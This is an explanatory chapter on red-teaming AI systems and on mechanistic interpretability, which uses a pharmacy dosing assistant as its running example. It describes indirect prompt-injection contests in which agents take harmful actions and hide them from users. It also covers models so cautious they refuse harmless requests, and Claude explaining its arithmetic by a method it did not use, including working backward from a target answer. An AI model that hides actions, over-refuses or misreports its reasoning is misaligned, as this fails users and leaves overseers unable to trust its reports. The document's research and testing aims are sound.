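*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year, at first mainly to look for conventional security flaws and inputs that fool classifiers.

Anyone who can type can red-team a chatbot. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack language models, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. In 2023 attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON were the testers in what was then the largest AI red-teaming event. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that testers in these two exercises had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Many kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have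 gone untried.

### An engagement, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 red-teaming operations, which covered over 100 Microsoft products between 2021 and October 2024. They report their experience rather than an experiment, but they describe the work in enough detail to apply it to the pharmacy.

The red team starts with a *threat model*, which states who might cause harm, what they want, and what access and skill they have. Microsoft's version lists the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness they exploit and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working backwards, because a team that starts from its favourite attacks tends to find problems that don't matter. At the pharmacy, the impact to prevent is a patient taking a lethal dose. The actor might be someone trying to get more of an opioid than the doctor prescribed,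 an outsider who can alter a web page that the assistant consults, or a parent who types a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms by mistake.

Next, the pharmacy and the red team agree on scope and rules, which cybersecurity teams call *rules of engagement*. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI teams adopt them. The organisation hosting the test defines what the team may attack, protects good-faith testers from legal action and says when they may publish. The testers promise to stay within those limits. The pharmacy would probably let the team test a copy of the whole system, with its filters in place and a pharmacist checking flagged answers, but no real patients. Feffer and colleagues recommend that both sides also settle in advance how much risk is acceptable, and whether the testers' time and tools match those of the people they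 are imitating.

Microsoft's red team found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated methods usually need full access to the model, which most real attackers don't have. The team also attacks the software around the model, since an attacker will take the easiest route.

When something goes wrong, the tester records the model's version, its instructions and settings, and the full conversation. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the tester has to send it several times. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. If a message to the pharmacy assistant produces a tenfold overdose in 3 runs out of 50, the tester should record both numbers and whether the assistant flagged the answer for the pharmacist.

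Someone then rates the failure's severity by how much harm it would do and how likely anyone is to cause it. A tenfold overdose caused by a parent's typing error should rank above one that takes an expert a week to produce. A pharmacist needs to do this rating, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can identify hate speech well enough but are unreliable judges in specialised fields such as medicine.

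The red team usually leaves the repair to others. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI red team, told Microsoft Research's podcast that her team is like an "indicator light", while measurement is the full workup and the product team is the mechanic. The supplier of the pharmacy's model could retrain it on the failed conversation. The pharmacy could also add a few lines of ordinary software to block any dose above the national formulary's maximum, however the patient worded the question.

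Finally, the team retests by sending the original message again, then variations on it, then some harmless questions to check that the repair hasn't broken anything. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls red-teaming "performative" unless someone tracks, ranks and fixes the problems found, then checks the fixes. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of testing, fixing and retesting.

### Experts, crowds and machines

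In the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the testers were handpicked experts, crowds or other language models. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, and experts sometimes got versions of a model without its safeguards. Such time and access let experts explore difficult risks properly. But the choice of experts also affects which risks are missed, since a team of chemists and security engineers may never consider how a tired parent would use the model.

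Crowds are more varied than expert teams, but their members have less time and expertise. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd open-ended instructions and generous resources. Later competitions, which ran for weeks and paid for results, came closer to this.

In automated red-teaming, as *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes it, one language model writes an attack, the target responds, another model scores the exchange, and the first uses the score to adjust its next attempt. This is far cheaper than paying people, and it also finds things that people miss. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often fail to discover effective inputs that look unnatural, and cites work in which the most capable attacking models did about as well as experienced humans.

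*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks using 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on a public platform. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only 5.2% of users automated anything. Users chose their own approach, and those who can write an automated attack are probably more skilled, so some of the gap may be due to skill rather than automation. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation heavily but have people decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and judge how an answer would affect someone in distress. The pharmacy could reasonably have its pharmacist write a few dozen worrying situations, use a program to generate thousands of variations, and have the pharmacist read whatever the program flags.

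### Two large competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran one on AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 anonymised models break stated policies in 44 simulated jobs, such as working as an assistant with access to medical records. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and human experts heard appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and that every model broke every type of policy at least once. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack successfully.

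A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, focused on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

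| | March–April 2025 contest | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Route of attack | Chat, or material the agent reads | Only material the agent reads |
| What counts as success | The agent breaks a policy | The agent takes a harmful action and usually also hides it |

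In the second contest, the total number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end. If the participants had been using up a small number of weaknesses, the total would have levelled off.

The attackers had some unrealistic advantages, such as seeing the whole conversation before writing their attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That bound seems too low, because more skilled attackers, or the same ones with more time, might have done better. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the contest, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

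The arena has since run regularly, with rounds up to August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week public contest with prizes for attacks on agents in the form their developers deploy.

### What an attack success rate measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts that a judge counts as successful. It depends on what counts as an attempt as much as on the model. In the 2025 contest, the rate was about 3.4% per attempt (62,000 out of 1.8 million), but it averaged 12.7% per user session and was 100% per type of policy. In the second contest, the rate was 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging, since people mostly submit attacks that seem to have worked.

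The results of the two contests don't show whether agents became safer between them. In the first, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions. In the second, the worst model failed in 8.5% of attempts. The second figure is a share of attempts rather than sessions, uses a stricter definition of a successful attack, and comes from different scenarios and models.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had.

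They found the same mistake in a published study of attacks. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. But for the older method they took one response to each harmful request, while for their own they took 392 and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. If a single response has a probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in K independent tries is

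1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success in K = 392 tries is about 0.98. A method that rarely works can look nearly perfect if it gets enough tries. The rate over many tries is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, but comparing it with a single-try rate is a mistake.

The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that each rate accurately measures what it should. A rate can fail this condition if, for example, the test requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks got two OpenAI models to break a ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests behind this figure and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

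The judge can also be wrong. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Imagine two models that both fail half the time. On the first model's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and on the second model's answers it has 0.90 and 0.30. It is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it reports a rate of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, and the first looks much safer. Real judges do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook one model's particular way of being safe for harmful behaviour.

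Unequal effort is also a problem, even within a single contest. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 contest, after participants had practiced for weeks, which may have raised the rate of successful attacks on it. In the second contest, similar numbers of people attacked most of the models, but a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

A high attack success rate can also be uninformative. Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models can't help anyone tell them apart.

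Suppose one supplier tells the pharmacy that attacks on its model succeed 2% of the time, and a rival reports 9%. The manager has no reason to prefer the first supplier, whose testers may have been less persistent. To compare the models, the manager would have to hire one team to attack both, with the same goals, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors have been checked separately on each model.

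### How far the cybersecurity analogy goes

Sinha and colleagues think that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity. Most AI products surround a model with a lot of ordinary software, and attackers don't care which part they break. Yet AI and cyber red-teaming hardly overlap. In the literature they draw on, none of the 69 papers on cyber red-teaming describes a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red-teaming reports agreeing terms with the host beforehand.

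Much of the older practice carries over, including threat models, rules of engagement and orderly disclosure. Disclosure matters because different companies' models often share weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues mention a flaw that exposed training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

The analogy is weaker for repairs. One of Microsoft's operations found that an outdated component in a video-processing product could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product team knew what was wrong, where it was and how to fix it, so they updated the component and isolated it from the network.

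If the pharmacy's model gives a dangerous dose in response to a strange message, the supplier can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code. The supplier can add the conversation to the training data and retrain, but this adjusts a huge number of the model's internal values. The model may then answer that message safely but still fail on a close variant. It may also become worse at something else. Feffer and colleagues cite research by Röttger and colleagues on models that had become so cautious that they refused to say how to buy a can of Coke. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team often doesn't know why, how likely it is to happen again or which other prompts would do the same.

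Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also has flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that routes internet traffic between networks, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, add layers of protection and try to make new attacks expensive. They treat each attack as one instance of a wider flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. This seems the right response, but it means that a supplier who claims to have fixed a flaw has probably blocked only one instance of it.

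Cybersecurity doesn't offer a solution to AI's measurement problem either. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Microsoft Research that measures of what works are very hard to find, even though the subject is rich in data. When a board asks how much risk a new defence will remove, he said, "we find that really hard".

### "Security theater"

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer and colleagues examined the six public exercises and 104 research papers to see what the term meant in practice. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what to report. Only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and often there was no way to tell whether the developers had fixed it. All six exposed problems, but none led the developer to withhold the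 model. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as offensive language, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater", a show that reassures the public without protecting it. They criticise how companies and officials use red-teaming but accept that the practice has value. They report that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

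Judging red-teaming only by the lack of blocked releases would be unfair, because a developer may be right to release a model after repairing the faults a team found. But outsiders often couldn't see whether faults had been found and repaired. The six cases are also from 2023 or earlier, and they include only what companies chose to disclose.

CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, attributes much of the problem to how people interpret the results. A promise to "red-team this model for safety" sounds like a promise that the model will be safe, but red-teaming can only show that certain weaknesses exist at a certain time. CSET suggests attacking both protected and unprotected versions of the model to see how much difference the safeguards make, and repeating the exercise as the model changes.

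Three of the five people who criticised red-teaming as theatre (Feffer, Sinha and Heidari) later co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which treats the lack of structure as a problem AI teams can fix by borrowing from cybersecurity. The competitions already meet some of the objections. They publish their rules, their definition of a successful attack and the success rate against each model, and government institutes helped judge the 2025 contest. They still keep most of the successful attacks private because someone might use them.

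One of Feffer and colleagues' objections would remain even with better procedures. A team inside the company is unlikely to recommend blocking a release because it has a stake in the product, while an outside team may recommend blocking it but usually lacks the power to do so. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining the two, provided the developer discloses the team's recommendations and its own response.

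## Mechanistic interpretability: explaining behaviour from the inside

Microsoft's red team often couldn't say why a prompt had produced a harmful answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the reason inside the network. They argue that two models can behave alike on every test for different reasons, and that people need to know those reasons to predict what each model will do with a new kind of question.

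Suppose two suppliers each offer a pharmacy a model that answers questions about children's doses of one drug. One model multiplies the child's weight by 10 mg per kilogram. The other always answers 200 mg, the figure that appears most often beside the drug's name in its training data. The models get the same score on a test because every child in it weighs about 20 kg. But when a parent asks about a baby of 8 kg, the first model answers 80 mg and the second answers 200 mg, two and a half times too much.

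A tester who suspected copying could expose it with one question about a lighter child. Shortcuts that nobody thinks to test for are harder to catch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them up. Test photographs from the same source would also show fingers, so the models would still score well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a good test score predicts good behaviour in use only if the model has learned a suitable mechanism, which the score can't establish.

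Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is demanding because a model may use one mechanism on the inputs that researchers study and another elsewhere. An explanation of the dose calculation helps predict how the model responds to strange messages only if it also covers what would make the model stop calculating.

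Researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every internal value in a network, change any of them and run the same input again.

### Features and superposition

The models behind chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from other tokens, for example by carrying "8 kg" forward to the place where the model is about to write the dose. *Multilayer perceptrons*, or MLPs, then transform the information at each position. Both add their output to what is already there, so the vector after layer ℓ is

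h_ℓ = h₀ + everything that attention heads and MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ

where h₀ is the starting vector for the token. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream* and the numbers in it *activations*. Because it is a sum, they can ask what each component contributed.

The obvious way to read a network is one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. Many researchers therefore look for features that are directions in the space of activations, which may involve thousands of neurons at once. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

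h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one concept, such as body weight or ibuprofen, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. Adding more of φ to the activations should then push the model's behaviour towards the concept.

The *superposition hypothesis* explains why individual neurons are so hard to interpret. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Only two perpendicular directions fit in two dimensions, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. When one of the three features is active at strength 1, the other two each register −0.5, and the network can discard negative values. This works as long as the features are rarely active together. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, but each neuron then helps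 represent many features.

Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses that hold in some settings. Researchers have steered models along single directions, but have also found concepts that models represent as curves or in more complicated ways. Neurons can respond to several concepts even in networks with enough dimensions to keep them apart.

### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is the sum of a few features out of a huge number, a second network may be able to take it apart. This is the job of a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts each activation vector into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Training minimises the average of

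L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

over a large number of activations. The symbols are:

- h, the activation vector taken from the model under study
- E, the encoder, which turns h into z
- z, the list of feature strengths, usually several times longer than h
- D, the decoder, which rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths
- ‖h − D(z)‖², the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one
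- ‖z‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in z, which serves as the penalty for using many features
- λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy

If λ = 0.1 and the autoencoder rebuilds an activation from two features with strengths 2 and 1, leaving an error of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. If it uses ten features whose strengths total 6 and reduces the error to 0.3, the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.9. Training favours the two-feature version, which is slightly less accurate but easier to interpret.

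Training penalises the total strength of the active features. Penalising their number would be more natural, but small adjustments don't change that number, so it can't be used to guide training. Penalising total strength also weakens features that are clearly present. A popular variant avoids this by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models. The features come without names, so researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what the passages have in common, or use a language model to do this.

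Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which the results can mislead. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features almost never activate. A general feature can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. So if the "body weight" feature didn't activate on a message, a pharmacy researcher couldn't conclude that the model had ignored the weight.

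Training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points often produces dictionaries that share fewer than half their features. Frequent, clear features tend to recur but rare ones don't, which is a problem for anyone looking for signs of rare failures. Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one workable way of dividing up the activations, since other dictionaries may reconstruct them just as well.

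### Three claims of different strength

Even if the researcher finds a feature for the child's weight, the model may not use it when choosing a dose. Barez and colleagues warn that papers use the same words for conclusions of very different strength, so it helps to state which of three claims the evidence is meant to support.

| Claim | At the pharmacy | Test it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
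| The information is present | The child's weight can be read from the activations | Predict the weight from activations on new messages | Whether the model uses it |
| The model uses the information | The weight inside the model affects the dose | Change the internal weight, leave the message alone and see whether the dose changes | What else affects the dose |
| The explanation is complete | The model multiplies weight by 10 mg, and nothing else matters | Disrupt everything outside the explanation, then check its predictions on new kinds of message | Inputs unlike any that the researcher tried |

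### Probes: what information is present

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to read one property from a model's activations. The usual form is

P(property) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function again. To test whether the pharmacy's model represents a child as lighter than 20 kg, the researcher could collect 2,000 messages, label each one by the child's weight, record the activations and train the probe on half of them. If it classifies the other half correctly, the information is present in a form that a simple formula can read.

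Probes take little compute, and researchers can run them while a model is in use. But a probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, so if messages about light children also tend to contain the word "baby", it may detect that word instead. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task itself rather than detect something the model has computed. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels and seeing how much worse it does.

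Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation. The weight appears in the parent's message, so the activations very likely contain some trace of it. The copying model might well carry that trace through every layer and still answer 200 mg.

### Activation patching: what the model uses

Researchers test whether a model uses some piece of information by changing it inside the network. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other and see how the output changes.

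Suppose the researcher gives the calculating model a message about a child who weighs 8 kg, then the same message with the weight changed to 20 kg. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate token a score, called a *logit*. For simplicity, we treat each dose as one token. The researcher subtracts the logit for "200 mg" from the logit for "80 mg", so a positive result means the model favours 80 mg.

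| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 8 kg message | 4.0 |
| 20 kg message | −2.0 |
| 20 kg message, with one attention head's output copied from the 8 kg run | 2.5 |

The two messages produce a gap of 6 points, and the patch restores 2.5 − (−2.0) = 4.5 of them, or 75%. The model now favours 80 mg although the weight in the message is still 20 kg. This is good evidence that the head carries information about weight that the model uses.

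Barez and colleagues give the formula for patching in the opposite direction:

s = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's activations replaced)

Here M is the measurement, such as the logit difference, and s is how far M falls. If putting the head's 20 kg output into the 8 kg run lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, then s is 3, or half the gap. The two percentages needn't agree, because the first patch measures how much the head can do by itself and the second measures how much the model depends on it. When researchers disable a component, others sometimes compensate, which makes the component look less important than it is. Percentages for different components needn't add up to 100 either.

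The copying model gives the same answer to both messages, so patching has no difference to restore, and the researcher has found the fault without looking inside the model. Patching is more useful for working out how a difference arises, for example whether the model takes the weight from the parent's message or from an old record earlier in the conversation.

Researchers can map a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, by patching the connections between components as well as the components themselves. Testing every connection separately is slow. A faster method estimates the importance of every connection at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each connection's activation by how sensitive the output is to that activation. These estimates can be wrong where the network's response is strongly nonlinear.

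### Putting internal states into words

A transformer's last step multiplies its final activation vector by a fixed matrix, W_U, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The *logit lens* applies this step to the vector from an earlier layer, which shows which tokens would score highest if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers, because later layers change how the network encodes information.

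Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for those changes with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The derivative is a table of how far each number in the final vector would move if each number at layer ℓ rose slightly. They average it over a thousand prompts, and over the current token and all later ones. The result describes what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. To read a layer, they compute

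softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This shows only that the concept was present. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

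On 50 prompts that needed an unspoken intermediate step like this, these swaps made the matching new answer the model's top choice 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. To test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

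Their experiment with foreign-language passages shows especially clearly that a model can represent a concept without using it for a given task. Using the lens, the researchers found the word "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language of a Spanish passage, name a famous author who wrote in that language, continue the passage or spot a French sentence inserted into it. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and spotted the French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages. A researcher who saw only the list of words would have assumed that the model used "Spanish" in all four tasks.

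The lens can also miss information that affects the model's behaviour. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens's word list. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were and gave a number in reply. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens might miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way.

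The lens also covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and it produces mostly noise in the first third of the network. The part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variance, though that part seems to matter far more than its size suggests. For one set of prompts, the researchers built a separate representation of the intermediate concept and split it into the part the lens can describe and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and is about its own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and outsiders can run the method on other open models.

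Some researchers instead train a second language model, usually a copy of the first, to answer questions about the first model's activations. It can answer in full sentences, which are more convenient than a list of words but harder to trust. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that a model can pass the standard tests for these second models without access to the activations. A good score therefore doesn't show that the second model is using the activations.

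### Attribution graphs

Patching may show that the MLP in layer 14 matters, but "the MLP in layer 14" isn't much of an explanation. An *attribution graph* traces how features influence one another on the way to a single output token. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict what the MLPs will produce from what goes into them, using a small number of active features. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and to later ones.
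2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLPs, which gives a replacement model built largely from features.
3. They run the replacement on one prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model and add error terms to cover whatever the transcoder got wrong. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. A "weighs 8 kg" feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.5 to an "answer is about 80" feature contributes 1.5.
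5. They discard the weak connections, group similar features and label the groups.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening features in that model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, which makes it less impressive. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers completely replaced the activations of an 18-layer model without using error terms, its top prediction agreed with the original's on only about 50% of prompts. The attention patterns are also fixed, so the graph can show that information about weight moved from the parent's message to the answer, but not why the attention heads attended to the weight rather than the age.

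### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, they asked it to add 36 and 59. Nobody had programmed the model to add, so it could have memorised the answer or learned the method taught in schools.

The graph showed neither. The model worked along two routes at once:

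- On one route, features for numbers of roughly the right size combined to give the approximate size of the sum.
- On the other, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, fed into a feature that worked like an entry in an addition table, which indicated that the answer ends in 5.

The model then combines the two results without carrying a 1. If the rough route puts the total between, say, 88 and 97, and the other route gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95.

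When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned separately to do arithmetic in whatever way produced correct answers. The model may have no access to the steps it used, so it was not necessarily hiding anything.

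The chief pharmacist should therefore be wary if the model explains a dose by writing "I multiplied the weight by 10 mg". The explanation may describe a correct way to calculate the dose but not how the model arrived at it. Anthropic's summary of this research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, includes a calculation in which Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and worked out steps that led there.

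Work on other models gives the addition result some support. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that, in the models it covers, the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the sum, while attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether the sum is odd or even. This resembles the split between rough size and exact remainder in the addition result.

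Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a shape that combines a line with circles. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm. For example, on a dial with ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart, 6 sits at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. A dial like this could serve as Claude's addition table. The three accounts come from different models and different methods, so they may describe one strategy at different levels of detail or several strategies that look alike.

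Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they drew their published examples from the successes, so the addition result is much clearer than the result a researcher should expect for a typical prompt. The addition prompt was also a short sum with one right answer, and a parent's rambling message about a feverish child would probably be harder to analyse.

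Newer tools have made some of these computations easier to see. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Their lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers. Patching confirmed that each number mattered at the same layers where it appeared. This shows the order of the steps but not how the model carries out each one, which the graph of 36 + 59 was meant to explain.

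### When an explanation is complete

To explain a behaviour completely, a circuit must be both necessary and sufficient for it. Researchers test necessity by disabling the circuit, which should damage the behaviour, and sufficiency by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input, which should leave the behaviour intact. Barez and colleagues say that circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small enough to understand, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. The rest may come from backup routes or from parts of the model that handle unusual cases, which the chief pharmacist worries about most.

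*Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation more strictly. The researcher shuffles whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the claim is that only the drug and the child's weight affect the dose, the researcher can replace the model's activations with those from a message about a child with a different name and illness but the same drug and weight. The dose should stay the same. If it changes, the explanation has left something out.

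Scale is a further problem, because most current methods explain why a model produced a single token, whereas a patient reads a whole answer. Researchers can combine the results from many prompts into one circuit for a task such as calculating doses. But that circuit describes only how the model processes the prompts they chose, which, as with a benchmark, may not represent the prompts it receives in use.

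A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee a repair. Barez and colleagues point to research in which finding where a model stores something didn't reliably show where to intervene to change it. If the supplier found and suppressed the part of the copying model that produces "200 mg", the model might output the next most common dose instead.

### The ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and feared that AI would become extremely powerful before anyone could understand it. Barez and colleagues use "ambitious" for the still more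 demanding aim of complete causal understanding of a model's computations, even at great expense.

A full account of a network is worth seeking because it would reveal problems that a search for known ones would miss, such as a shortcut nobody suspected. Some researchers try to make such an account easier to reach by training models that are easier to analyse. For example, they force most of a network's connections to zero, which produces much smaller circuits. Such training is still unstable and hard to scale up.

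In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead recommend choosing a concrete problem, finding a task on which progress can be measured, and trying the simplest method first. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can try to steer a model's behaviour, monitor it or remove particular concepts without a complete explanation. A pragmatic researcher at the pharmacy might build a probe that flags answers when the model's internal state suggests uncertainty about the child's weight, and judge the probe by how many bad doses it catches.

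The two programmes disagree partly about whether understanding one model helps researchers understand the next. It will if different models learn similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence that some patterns of computation recur across models, but only fragile evidence that internal representations converge. If representations don't converge, even a complete account of one model may be of little use for understanding its successor, and developers replace models within months. This counts against the ambitious programme, at least until the work needs far fewer resources.

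The pragmatic programme relies on a measurable task, which may not resemble the real problem closely enough. A probe that catches planted dosing errors could miss the kind the model makes by itself. The programme's advantage is that people can discover such a mismatch fairly quickly by comparing the probe with a plain reading of the model's answers. Barez and colleagues say that much of the field has assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

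## Assurance: arguing that a system is safe enough for its use

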